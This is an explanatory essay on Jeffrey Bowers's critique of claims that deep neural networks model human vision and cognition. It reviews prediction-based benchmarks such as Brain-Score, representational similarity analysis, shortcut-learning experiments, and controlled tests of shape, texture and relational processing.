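# Jeffrey Bowers's critique of claims that deep networks model human minds

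## What Bowers disputes and the kind of test he asks for

Jeffrey Bowers is a professor of psychology at the University of Bristol who studies perception, language and memory using computer models and experiments on people. From 2017 to 2022 he led a European project comparing how people and artificial neural networks generalise, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffrey Bowers*. He has become one of the more persistent critics of the claim, common in neuroscience and AI research, that when these networks do what people do, they do it in roughly the same way.

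A deep neural network ("network" from here on) is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the signals from the layer before it, usually puts the total through a nonlinear function, and passes the result on (Guest and Martin, 2023, *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*). A learning procedure runs through many examples and adjusts the strengths of the connections between units to reduce the network's errors. In vision, the best-known collection of examples is ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand categories. When the annual ImageNet competition ended in 2017, 29 of the 38 competing teams had passed 95% accuracy, which is as good as people or better.

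### The "best models" claim

Deep networks came out of computer science, and neuroscientists then took them up as models of the brain. Bowers states his objection most fully in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with 29 commentaries and a reply. The article opens by quoting several other researchers, including Mehrer and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that networks "provide the current best models of visual information processing in the primate brain". Bowers and his co-authors acknowledge that the people they quote also call the networks far from perfect, but they complain that the resemblances get all the attention.

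Three findings support the claim:

- Networks classify photographs more accurately than any other model.
- Networks best predict which mistakes people make when they classify objects.
- Networks best predict brain signals, such as the firing of single cells in monkeys or the blood-flow changes that a scanner picks up in people.

Bowers accepts that the networks are very good at recognising objects. In an interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 165 Jeffrey Bowers* (2023), he called them "an amazing engineering feat" and said he was a fan of neural networks "in a lot of ways". He disputes the inference that, because they perform well, they work like human minds. A network can outperform people and still work differently, so the first finding is little evidence of likeness, and the argument is mostly over the other two. He also said he was drawn in by the reference lists of papers announcing the best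 model of human vision, which cited almost nothing from a century of psychological research on the subject.

### Prediction-based and controlled experiments

Bowers and colleagues call the kind of study behind the second and third findings a "prediction-based experiment". Researchers take a set of pictures that differ in many ways at once (category, size, colour, texture, orientation) and record how people or monkeys respond to them. They then score how well the network's outputs or internal activity predict those responses, averaged over the whole set. They do not test which features of the pictures produced the score.

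In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one chosen factor and compares the results. Bowers's example is to show people photographs and line drawings of the same objects under the same viewing conditions. A line drawing keeps an object's shape but drops most of its colour and texture, so if people do as well with the drawings, they must be relying mostly on shape. Biederman and Ju reported in 1988 that adults classify line drawings as quickly as colour photographs, and researchers can run the same test on a network. Even a study that varied its pictures systematically becomes a prediction-based experiment if researchers average over the conditions to get a score.

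One objection is that researchers who compare networks do manipulate the networks themselves. Love and Mok (2023), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux*, point out that machine-learning papers routinely change one component of a model at a time. Bowers and colleagues had partly anticipated this. In their view, most compared networks differ in several ways at once. Even when only one thing differs, the networks are still scored on unmanipulated pictures, so it remains unclear which visual properties the better network uses.

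Bowers's underlying worry is about confounds. A confound is a feature that varies together with the one of interest, so that either could explain a result. Bowers gave an example in the Brain Inspired interview. Cats and aeroplanes each have a characteristic shape and a characteristic texture. If the brain identifies a cat by its shape and a network identifies it by its fur, the network's activity could still predict the brain's quite well, because shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs.

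When two features are equally useful, the one a learner relies on depends partly on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the same data. Pictures in which the features always coincide cannot reveal that preference, so researchers need pictures in which they vary separately. Bowers wants a model to have human inductive biases, and a network that reaches human accuracy through different ones is, for his purposes, a poor model.

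Bowers and colleagues borrow an illustration from Guest and Martin, that a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock even though one has a circuit and the other has gears. In a commentary, *Explananda and explanantia in deep neural network models of neurological network functions* (2023), Moldoveanu replied that each clock does model the other in one sense, since each reproduces the other's function. That seems right, and if "model" means something that does the same job, a good network already qualifies. But the quotations Bowers objects to are about processing in the brain, so the dispute is over mechanism rather than function.

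Guest and Martin make the same point in logical terms. They reconstruct the field's reasoning as: if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what people do; this model correlates; therefore it does what people do. The first premise implies that a network that fails to do what people do will not correlate with human data. But when a network fails in this way, researchers do not draw that conclusion. They say that it needs different training or an extra mechanism. Guest and Martin infer that nobody really believes the premise. They hold that a good fit to the data is necessary in a model but not sufficient.

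Bowers also made a more practical complaint in the Brain Inspired interview, asking what anyone learns when one network scores 0.50 on a benchmark and the next scores 0.56. The gain might come from processing shape better or from something irrelevant, and the score doesn't help researchers decide what to change next. When a network fails a controlled experiment, researchers at least learn what needs fixing.

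### Severe tests

Bowers takes his standard of evidence from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo. He and his colleagues call a test severe if a model would very probably fail it when wrong in a way that matters, and would be unlikely to fail it otherwise. Mayo also sets a weaker, minimum requirement, under which data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was practically incapable of finding any flaws the claim had.

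In the cat example, the claim is that a network recognises objects by shape, as people do, and the evidence is a high score for predicting brain responses to ordinary photographs. But a network that used texture might well have scored high too, because shape and texture go together so closely. Even a very high score is therefore weak evidence for the claim. An experiment that puts the texture of one animal on the shape of another could easily have produced results that count against the claim, so passing it would be meaningful evidence that the network uses shape.

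Mayo discussed this use of her work in a January 2026 blog post, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. She reads Bowers's team as arguing that many celebrated demonstrations that networks resemble human minds fail even the weak requirement, because no one did anything that would have exposed the claim as false. She separates this from the engineering problem of building more accurate models, and notes that a different claim, such as that networks are useful for studying cognition, would have to be assessed separately.

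Mayo also recommends calling Bowers's "negative results" "falsifying", because "negative" invites confusion with the null results of ordinary significance testing, where a study merely fails to find evidence of an effect. A result showing that a network and a person track different things is stronger than that. As she understands the case, adjusting a network until its output matches people's would not rescue the original claim. Mayo says that she has no expertise in the field and assumes that the experiments were sound, so she supports the form of the argument but does not assess whether the networks really fail.

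### The argument from optimisation

Bowers also has a theoretical reason to expect networks and people to differ. When the 2023 article appeared, the top-ranked networks had all been optimised to classify objects, and Bowers and colleagues doubt that human vision was optimised for that task.

Bowers and his colleagues favour the view that the visual system's main task is to work out what is in the world from the image on the retina. Naming objects is one use of the result, and reasoning about a scene is another. Different scenes can produce the same image, so the visual system has to rely on rules of thumb, such as grouping elements that lie close together. It is unclear whether training on labels could ever teach a network these rules.

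They add that the argument does not depend on this account. Evolution modifies what is already there, under pressures that change over time. They cite the psychologist Gary Marcus's example of the human spine, which is prone to injury because it is adapted from a horizontal spine that suited four-legged animals. An engineer starting afresh would do better. They also describe simulations by Lehman and Stanley (2011), in which virtual robots evolved with rewards only for behaving differently from the others ended up walking further than those evolved with rewards for walking as far as possible. Pursuing a goal directly can lead to dead ends, and the useful intermediate steps may look irrelevant to the goal.

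Bowers had made a similar case in 2012, when he and C. J. Davis criticised Bayesian theories of mind, which hold that people combine evidence with prior expectations in a nearly optimal way. They called many of these theories "just-so stories". Bowers and colleagues later restated the objection: such theories take little account of evolutionary history or the physical limits of brains, so a model can fit human performance on a set of tasks while working quite differently from a human mind. Bowers's research page at the University of Bristol describes the theories as "largely post-hoc". Griffiths and colleagues published a reply the same year as the original critique. In both disputes, Bowers objects to inferring that a system does a task the way people do because it does the task well.

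The argument gives a reason to expect differences but cannot show that any exist. Different histories can lead to similar solutions, and the robot simulations, if anything, show that an ability can develop in an unexpected way. Bowers and colleagues themselves say that these considerations do not rule out current networks being good models.

Two of their critics, Summerfield and Thompson (2023), agree with them in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream* that labelling photographs is a poor stand-in for what vision evolved to do, which includes understanding scenes and guiding action. Summerfield and Thompson conclude that researchers should train networks on more realistic problems, and regard a return to hand-built models as a step backwards.

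### Objections and replies

Bowers and colleagues list four approaches worth pursuing, and the first is to keep working with standard networks while changing their design and training to fit the results of psychological experiments. Several commentators therefore misread Bowers when they took him to be telling psychologists to give up on networks. There is a real disagreement, however, over whether a model of vision must be able to process photographs before it can be considered, a requirement that Bowers and colleagues reject.

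Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agree with Bowers that some of the "best models" claims are exaggerated. But they object that he writes as if prediction hardly mattered, and they argue that a theory that predicts nothing cannot be trusted. They also say that any failure of current networks shows only what networks can't do now, since several earlier weaknesses have shrunk or disappeared.

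Bowers and colleagues reply that both kinds of experiment involve prediction. In a controlled experiment, the model has to predict how performance changes from one condition to another, and success contributes to an explanation. Even a perfect score on unmanipulated pictures would not show how the network achieved it. The two sides are closer here than their titles suggest, since Wichmann and his colleagues say in a footnote that a successful model must handle data from hypothesis-driven experiments as well as observational data. The snapshot point is a fair warning against saying that networks will never be like humans, but it does not support claims that the networks of 2019 or 2021 already were.

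Golan, Taylor, Schütt and colleagues (2023) raise a harder objection. They argue that controlled experiments reflect the theoretical assumptions of whoever designed them and may miss what makes seeing difficult in realistic conditions. Bowers replies that large sets of natural photographs are biased too, and that their biases are harder to spot because nobody chose them deliberately. This reply doesn't seem to remove the bias from the controlled experiments he favors, and a model that passed only tidy laboratory tests would leave open whether it explains natural vision.

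Love and Mok see little point in falsifying models that everyone already knows to be wrong and incomplete. They would ask which model is most probable given the data, and would first require that a model of object recognition can recognise objects. They say that worrying about fine laboratory distinctions before then is like worrying about the window tint of a car with no engine. They cite Allen Newell, who warned in his 1973 essay "You can't play 20 questions with nature and win" that psychology's many clever experiments were not adding up to a coherent account of the mind.

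Bowers and colleagues answer that every science breaks complex phenomena into parts. They add that which model seems most probable depends on the data used to judge it, and that the data now in use leave out most of what psychologists know about vision. Newell's warning is partly persuasive against a checklist of unrelated effects. The objection to falsification seems weaker, because the claim being tested is that a network works like a person. People still make that claim, and it is not already known to be false.

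Michael Tarr argues in *My pet pig won't fly and I want a refund* (2023) that the strong statements about networks are marketing, and that few scientists are confused by them. He illustrates this with a man who buys a pig because the brochure showed pigs flying, then complains to the shop. Tarr would rather study what networks can do. Bowers and colleagues reply effectively that two of the other commentaries repeat the "best models" claim in earnest. Those two have more than 20 authors between them, many of them leaders in the field.

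Bowers also thinks the marketing affects what gets published. In *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, Bowers, Malhotra, Adolfi and colleagues (2023) partly blame peer review for the shortage of severe tests. They say reviewers and editors often want "solutions", meaning models that resemble people, before they will accept evidence that existing models do not.

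In a comment under Mayo's post, Bowers gave more recent cases. Two leading machine-learning conferences had rejected his group's toolkit of controlled vision experiments a total of three times, and one reviewer had objected that it did not show how to improve the models. *Nature* had declined his team's critique of Centaur, a language model presented in the journal as a model of human behaviour.

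This evidence consists of examples from researchers whose papers were rejected. Papers are rejected for many reasons, and Bowers does not compare acceptance rates for studies that report similarities and studies that report differences. Golan and colleagues doubt that the bias exists. The commentaries by Tarr and by Love and Mok show that some prominent researchers place little value on falsification, which makes Bowers's account more plausible but does not establish how common the attitude is among reviewers. Bowers mentions one sign of change, a recent competition that asked researchers to devise tests that make models fail. His verdict on the field as a whole was "some progress, but in my view, not much".

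## Evidence from scores for predicting brain activity and behaviour

Most of the brain-prediction scores that Bowers criticises come from one of two calculations. Both start with the responses of the brain and of a network's units to the same set of pictures.

### How researchers calculate the scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a brain with a network indirectly, since a monkey's neurons and a network's units don't pair off one to one. Within each system, the researcher takes every pair of pictures and calculates how far apart their patterns of activity are, for instance as one minus their correlation. This gives one table of distances for the brain and another for the network, and the RSA score is the correlation between the two tables. The method can even compare a brain scan with a computer program. But *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational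 Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) points out that the score doesn't show which features of the pictures produced the distances.

In an invented example with three pictures, one system relies on the shape of the object, and the other relies on the position of a coloured patch added to each picture.

| Pair of pictures | Distance in the shape system | Distance in the patch system |
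|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 2 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 9 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 8 |

Each distance in the last column is ten times the one beside it, so the correlation is exactly 1, although the two systems use different features. Swapping the dog's patch with the car's changes the patch distances to 9, 2 and 8, and the correlation drops to about −0.71, even though both systems still work the same way.

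The other calculation, neural predictivity, uses linear regression. For each recorded neuron, the researcher looks for a set of weights that turns the network's activity into a prediction of the neuron's response:

predicted response = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations of units in one layer, and the constant b and the weights stay the same for every picture. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) describe in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* how the public benchmark Brain-Score applies this method. It compresses the activations to fewer dimensions, fits each layer to one set of recordings, and uses the best-fitting layer to predict a separate set. A high score therefore means that some weighted mixture of the network's units predicts the neurons' responses well.

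Brain-Score then averages results across experimental conditions. One of its main sources is a study of two macaques that viewed thousands of pictures in which the experimenters had varied each object's size, position and orientation. Brain-Score gives each network a single number for all the pictures. In 2022 its website listed 18 benchmarks for behaviour, but Bowers and colleagues note that 17 of these were conditions of one study, and that the mean of the 17 counted for half of the behavioural score. Those conditions included a comparison of photographs with line drawings. A network that did well on photographs and badly on drawings could end up with the same average as one that was middling on both. The ranking would not show this difference, although the website also listed the results for each condition.

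### Networks that rely on planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that lets a network give right answers on its data but that people would not rely on. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) added shortcuts to a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. They enlarged each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and changed a single pixel. Its position and colour varied slightly between images but depended on the category, so one pixel out of 50,176 indicated the category. In other versions, they added speckled noise whose statistics differed between categories. They then trained two standard networks, which had already learned to classify ImageNet, on the altered images.

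With the planted pixel, the networks were almost always right. Without it, their accuracy fell to near chance, even though the aeroplane or horse was still in plain view. One of the two networks did somewhat better there than the other. When the researchers gave each picture a pixel belonging to another category, accuracy fell to chance or below, as one would expect if the networks were relying on the pixel and ignoring the object. The usual techniques for preventing overfitting made no difference. Replacing the first layer with fixed edge detectors modelled on cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, made the networks far less reliant on the planted features, but somewhat less accurate overall. That fits Bowers's view that human-like inductive biases may have to be built in. The experiment shows what networks do when a shortcut is available,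 but it doesn't measure how often that happens, and few real photographs contain so perfect a clue.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether a network that relies on a shortcut could still get a good RSA score. They used the macaque pictures described above and the existing recordings from inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway important for recognising objects. They trained one network on ImageNet and then on the plain pictures. They trained three others on copies with a small patch whose position depended on the category. These three learned to rely only on the patches, and performed at about chance without them.

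The three networks differed only in where the patches lay. For one network, the researchers put the patches for two categories far apart when the monkeys' cortex responded very differently to those categories, and close together when it responded similarly. That network matched the RSA score of the normally trained network. The other two, whose patch positions were unrelated or opposed to these differences in brain response, scored significantly lower.

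This result is weaker than it may look, because the researchers used the monkeys' own data to choose the winning positions, and the monkeys had never seen the patches. It shows only that a match is possible. In another simulation in the same paper, the researchers did not use brain data to choose the positions. They arranged the patches by a simple hierarchy of categories, with animate things near each other and away from inanimate ones, and faces closer to other faces than to bodies. The resulting network matched recordings from human cortex as well as a normally trained network did, and random positions did worse. This simulation raises a more realistic worry, because cats and dogs resemble each other in colour and texture as well as in shape, and differ from ships in all three.

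Dujmović and colleagues concede that they have not shown that such confounds exist in the picture sets researchers use, or that confounds produced any published score. They say that RSA itself is not at fault, and recommend using it to compare a system with a table of distances built from an explicit hypothesis. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a later paper from the group, argues that the confounds "likely exist". This inference is plausible given how categories cluster, but it does not identify a specific confound.

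Neural predictivity has a similar weakness. Bowers and colleagues reported unpublished results in which networks trained on patches predicted macaque activity much better when the patches were present. Here, the location of the patches didn't matter. This makes sense because regression does not compare distances. It needs only units that separate the categories, which it can weight to fit the activity.

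Other researchers have since found further problems with RSA. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks that each learned to report two features of a stimulus. Networks trained on the same pair of tasks should have been the most alike, but differences in the features' difficulty distorted the pattern of scores. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) mathematically analyses linear networks, which are much simpler than those used in vision. Two such networks can compute the same function and still have an RSA score that varies unpredictably, unless some constraint forces them into a single internal arrangement. The paper reaches a similar conclusion about linear predictivity. A low score is therefore not good evidence of a difference either, which affects how to interpret the failures Bowers cites. *Stimulus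 symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) identifies symmetry among the stimuli as another possible confound. In philosophy, Grujičić (2024) argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that RSA leaves open whether a network has the brain's actual mechanism, because the method allows different similarity measures.

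Even without a confound, a network could score highly for reasons other than similarity to the brain. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured how many independent dimensions a network's activity effectively varies along when it processes natural images. Networks with more dimensions tended to predict both monkey and human cortex better. Bowers and colleagues note that the trend held after controlling for factors such as layer depth and type of training. They suggest that a network may score highest because it gives the regression a richer set of features, even if it doesn't process images as a brain does. Elmoznino and Bonner interpret the result more favourably. They tested the predictions on new images and found that the same networks were also better at learning new categories. The correlation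 is consistent with good models of the cortex needing high dimensionality, but also with high dimensionality simply helping any regression.

### How stable the scores were

Even people who accepted Brain-Score's method had reason to be cautious about its 2022 rankings. According to Bowers and colleagues, its rating for inferotemporal cortex was based on five studies, with three monkeys in total and two very similar sets of images. Networks' scores on the two V1 benchmarks correlated at only 0.42. One network scored 0.783 on the first, which put it in the top ten, and 0.245 on the second, which put it outside the top 110. An average of two such different scores is weak evidence of which network is closer to V1. Networks with very different designs often scored about the same, and in some studies even untrained networks, which cannot recognise anything, predicted brain responses fairly well.

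The scores also varied with the pictures. In 2021, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam reported a more powerful brain-scanning experiment that used both familiar and unfamiliar objects. Earlier studies had found that the first layers of a network match V1 and later layers match later visual areas. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found high RSA scores only between early layers and V1 for familiar objects, and no high scores at any layer for unfamiliar ones. Their networks included CORnet-S, which its makers had called the "current best model" of the primate pathway for recognising objects. This is one dataset, but it casts doubt on the "best models" claim, because people can easily see the shape of an object they have never seen before.

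### Matching people's mistakes

The behavioural evidence depends heavily on the measure. Two observers who are both right most of the time will agree on most pictures by chance, so raw agreement overstates how alike they are. Error consistency corrects for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose that a person and a network each classify 80% of pictures correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0 if they agree on 68% and 0.5 if they agree on 84%. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, describe agreement beyond chance as a much stricter requirement than equal accuracy, since the network has to make errors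 on the same individual pictures as the person.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure in 2020 and found that trial-by-trial agreement between people and a range of networks was close to chance. CORnet-S did no better, despite one of the highest behavioural scores on Brain-Score. A year later they found clear improvement in networks trained on far more images, such as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge this but stress the gap that remained. On pictures that kept an object's edges but not its texture, error consistency between people and the ten top-ranked Brain-Score networks was 0.17.

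The improvement suggests that the early result was not a permanent limit, but it doesn't explain why the errors became more alike. Wichmann and Geirhos, who view deep networks much more favourably than Bowers does, still call them "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects. They also warn against ranking models on a single dimension of quality.

### Predicting brain responses to language

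Researchers have applied the same regression method to large language models, which are deep networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that, after allowing for noise in the recordings, the best of these models predicted nearly all of the variation in some recordings of people's responses to sentences.

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2022) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict the brain activity of people listening to 70 minutes of short stories. Bowers and colleagues report that the correlation between predicted and actual activity approached 0.02, which they give as about 0.004 of the variance. These figures are inconsistent, because the share of variance is the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.02 gives a share of 0.0004, while a share of 0.004 would need a correlation of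 about 0.063. On either figure, the model accounted for less than half of one per cent of the variance.

Brain scans are noisy, so even a perfect model of language would predict the raw signal imperfectly, and the size of the correlation is not decisive. Caucheteux and colleagues also found that the predictions correlated at 0.50 with how well people understood each story, and concluded that language models help to clarify how the brain understands language. Bowers's main objection is that they had not manipulated the stories to test any hypothesis. He and his colleagues suggest word frequency as one possible confound, since a story full of common words might be easier both to follow and to predict from. They do not show that word frequency was responsible, but comparing stories matched for it would test this directly. The same criticism applies to Schrimpf's much higher scores.

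### Defences of benchmarks

In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) reply to Bowers on behalf of the researchers who built Brain-Score. They argue that a shared, open benchmark lets anyone submit a model or add a test. They accuse Bowers of disputing the leading models "without producing alternatives" and of wanting a separate model for each phenomenon. They also welcome his list of psychological findings that networks fail to reproduce, and say they are turning it into new benchmarks.

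Bowers had already objected to this plan in the original article, noting that Brain-Score had previously included a study with controlled conditions but averaged over them. The complaint is fair, but an open benchmark does not have to average over conditions. It could score whether a network's accuracy falls from photographs to line drawings by as much as people's does. As alternatives, Bowers points to older psychological models such as Irving Biederman's recognition-by-components theory, in which people identify objects from simple parts and the relations between them. Such models explain many experimental results but cannot take a photograph as input, so Brain-Score cannot score them. Bowers also notes that PredNet, a network that shows some human-like visual illusions, ranked only 177th of 216 on Brain-Score.

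The 2022 Brain-Score rankings relied on a small number of studies, but Linsley and colleagues described the benchmark in 2025 as covering dozens of neural and behavioural experiments. More data would make the rankings more stable, though it would not remove confounds that the new picture sets share with the old ones.

Golan and colleagues call the choice between benchmarks and controlled experiments a false dichotomy, and want models that account for data from both and from everything in between. They concede, in a point close to Bowers's own, that studies with large sets of natural images may be inconclusive because nobody designed them to decide between mechanisms. They still defend the phrase "current best", arguing that networks predict people's errors and reaction times for individual images better than any alternative does. Bowers answers that networks win this comparison partly because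 it excludes models that cannot process photographs. Golan and colleagues could reasonably reply that a model able to process any image is easier to test severely. Researchers can, for example, generate pictures on which two networks disagree and see which network better matches people's responses.

Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love tried a more demanding test in 2022. They translated people's brain activity into the format of a network layer, substituted it for the layer's own activity, and let the remaining layers classify the object. The network could classify objects correctly from the brain data, which a correlation between the two does not guarantee. Areas all along the visual pathway matched the later layers best, so this study, too, did not find the stage-by-stage match reported in earlier work. Bowers's argument about confounds still applies. If shape and texture are correlated in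 the pictures used to fit the translation, the translation could turn a brain signal about shape into a network signal about texture, and the network would still give the right answer.

### Whether more accurate networks predict the brain better

For some years, networks that classified images more accurately also predicted brain activity better, which raised hopes that progress in AI would produce models of the brain as a by-product. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, argued that the mismatch with human vision was getting worse as networks grew. Their 2025 paper with Feng presents evidence for this from three datasets.

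As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, the best of them predicted Brain-Score's recordings from inferotemporal cortex better, until accuracy reached about 70% and they explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Beyond 70%, more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well. Researchers had already used these recordings about a decade earlier, so Linsley and colleagues turned to a newer set, in which monkeys looked at different parts of natural scenes. They tested hundreds of networks from a standard software library and found the same reversal. About 30% of the networks were as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. One of those four, released in 2023, predicted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019. None of the design or training features they examined explained why some of the more accurate networks predicted the brain better than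 others.

This result counts against the expectation that better performance automatically brings brain-like vision. Its support for Bowers is less straightforward, because it relies on the kind of score he distrusts. If a high score is weak evidence that a network works like a brain, a falling score is also weak evidence that it has stopped doing so.

The third dataset is more informative because it concerns which parts of a picture matter. People marked the regions they considered useful for recognising an object, and the researchers compared these with the regions that most affected each network's decision. Agreement peaked at about half of the variance, then dropped sharply as accuracy rose. The later networks relied more on backgrounds and even on text labels in the pictures. The methods for finding the regions that affect a network's decision have limits, and Wichmann and Geirhos judge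 that the resulting maps do not yet adequately explain what networks have learned. But researchers can change the background to test whether networks rely on it more than people do.

Linsley and colleagues also tried to reverse the trend by training networks to classify pictures while giving weight to the regions that people had marked. These networks predicted the activity of inferotemporal neurons significantly better and responded more like people to pictures altered to fool networks. They conclude that deep networks are still a workable way to model vision, but that researchers will have to train them for that purpose.

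## Evidence from controlled experiments on vision

Bowers's main evidence that networks process images differently from people comes from experiments in which researchers changed one property of the pictures and compared the effects. Most of these studies date from 2017 to 2022 and used convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image to detect the same patterns everywhere. Many newer vision networks are transformers, which cut the image into patches and learn which ones to combine, however far apart they are. A failure found in convolutional networks may not occur in transformers.

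### Shape and texture

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture by using software to put one object's texture on another object's shape. One picture showed a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly went by shape and saw a cat, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet relied more on texture. One network classified the picture as an elephant with 63.9% confidence. Its top three answers, which accounted for 99.9% of its confidence, did not include "cat". Bowers and colleagues point out that CORnet-S also classified mostly by texture, despite its high Brain-Score.

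Researchers usually summarise such tests with a shape-bias score:

shape bias = answers matching the shape ÷ (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture)

The shape-bias score ignores every picture for which the network gives neither the shape answer nor the texture answer. Suppose a network gives the shape answer for 20 pictures and the texture answer for 60, so its shape bias is 0.25. If further training ruins its ability to recognise textures, so that it gives only 5 texture answers, its score rises to 0.8 even though it still gives only 20 shape answers.

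Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They generated pairs of pictures in which both pictures contain the same 16 square patches, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network has to name both correctly. Recognising individual patches does not help, and guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time.

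The 86 networks they tested varied widely in their scores, and the best came close to human performance. Two transformers were about equally accurate on ImageNet, at roughly 75%, but the one trained on category labels solved 24% of the pairs, while the one trained to match pictures with text solved 78%. Training on pictures with swapped textures, a common remedy for texture bias, raised the shape-bias score but hardly improved performance on the pairs. When the researchers stopped patches in one successful transformer from exchanging information with distant patches, its score collapsed. Blocking exchange with only the nearby patches made little difference. This is the kind of evidence Bowers asks for, because it shows how the network gets the answer.

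Researchers have also questioned the original finding of texture bias. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) presents examples in which the supposedly pure texture contained parts of an object's outline. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately instead of setting them against each other. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts of an object, and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance considerably.

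That fits an earlier result that Bowers cites. In 2018, Baker and colleagues found that ImageNet networks could name some silhouettes. The networks did much worse when the researchers made the outline jagged, but rearranging the silhouette's parts hurt their performance less. People showed the opposite pattern. The term "texture bias" may therefore have partly misdescribed a real difference between people and the older networks, which made little use of an object's overall shape. Some newer networks no longer have this weakness, but others still do. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks still favour texture when it conflicts with shape, and that adding guidance from language during training shifts them towards shape.

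### Novel objects

People and networks might classify familiar objects differently only because they have seen different things, so in 2022 Malhotra and colleagues taught both to classify invented objects. Each category had its own shape and a second cue, such as a segment of a particular colour or a patch in a particular place, and either was enough to identify the category. People relied on shape and could not learn to use some of the second cues at all, while the networks relied much more on the second cues than on shape.

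The researchers then tried to train a network to rely on shape before it saw the invented objects. They trained a 50-layer convolutional network on pictures in which shape predicted the category and texture did not. Next they froze all but the last layer and trained the network on the invented objects. It still relied on the other cues. Bowers and colleagues take this to suggest that the difference between humans and networks does not come from training history.

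That conclusion seems too strong. The result shows that the frozen layers still carried information about colour and position, and that the last layer used it. Another kind of training might have left less of that information in the frozen layers. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports success with training modelled on how human vision develops, though it measures success by the shape-bias score.

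Vision-language models, language models that also take images, offer a rough comparison. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) found that three of these models generally had some bias towards shape over colour when they generalised from examples in a prompt, though its strength varied with the model and the task. Learning from a prompt does not change a model's connections, so the result doesn't show that the same models would have this bias if researchers trained them on Malhotra's objects.

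### Relations between parts

People also notice how an object's parts fit together. In 1996, Hummel and Stankiewicz taught people to identify figures made of short lines, then showed them two kinds of altered figure. In the first kind, a single line had moved from below the line it joined to above it, or the reverse. In the second, two lines had moved, which changed more of the picture but kept all the above-and-below relations. Across five experiments, people often mistook the second kind for the original but rarely made that mistake with the first.

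In work first released in 2021, Malhotra and colleagues gave such figures to networks, which mistook both kinds for the original even after training on these relations. In 2026, Bowers's group ran a similar test on 15 networks, including several transformers, and again found no human-like sensitivity to relations. The success of some transformers with the rearranged patches doesn't contradict this, because a network could learn that wolves and elephants have different layouts without treating "above" as a relation that stays the same when distances change.

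### Same or different

Judging whether two shapes are the same is one of the simplest forms of visual reasoning. Some researchers had reported that networks could do it, but they had tested them on pictures much like the training ones. In 2022, Puebla and Bowers trained convolutional networks on one set of shapes and tested them on others, such as arrows or plain lines. The networks failed on most of the new sets. They still failed on some sets even after training on all the others. A relation network, which is designed to compare objects, also failed on some sets.

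DiCarlo and colleagues object that the study tested no people and so provides "no empirical support" for a difference from humans. They are right about the missing data, but it is hard to believe that adults would struggle to say whether two arrows match, so the gap doesn't seem very damaging.

Newer models still have trouble with related tasks:

- *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) tested vision-language models on tasks such as recognising an object when it appears again, on which a human evaluator scored 100%. Many smaller models did no better than chance on any version. The leading models of the time did better but were inconsistent.
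- *BabyVision* (2026) found that leading models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, missed small differences in curvature and outline that people detect by matching the shapes directly.
- *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual problems. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%.

None of these studies used Puebla and Bowers's shapes, so they don't establish whether the original failure persists. They also measure only how well a model does a task, so a high score would not have shown that the model sees the way people do. But a model that can't do a task is clearly not a good account of how people do it.

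### Three-dimensional shape

In 2017, Erdogan and Jacobs asked people to judge which unfamiliar block-like objects were most similar. The best network matched people's judgements 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A Bayesian model that inferred the objects' three-dimensional shapes matched them 87% of the time. In a 2020 study of more natural-looking invented objects, German and Jacobs found that networks matched people's judgements less than 58% of the time.

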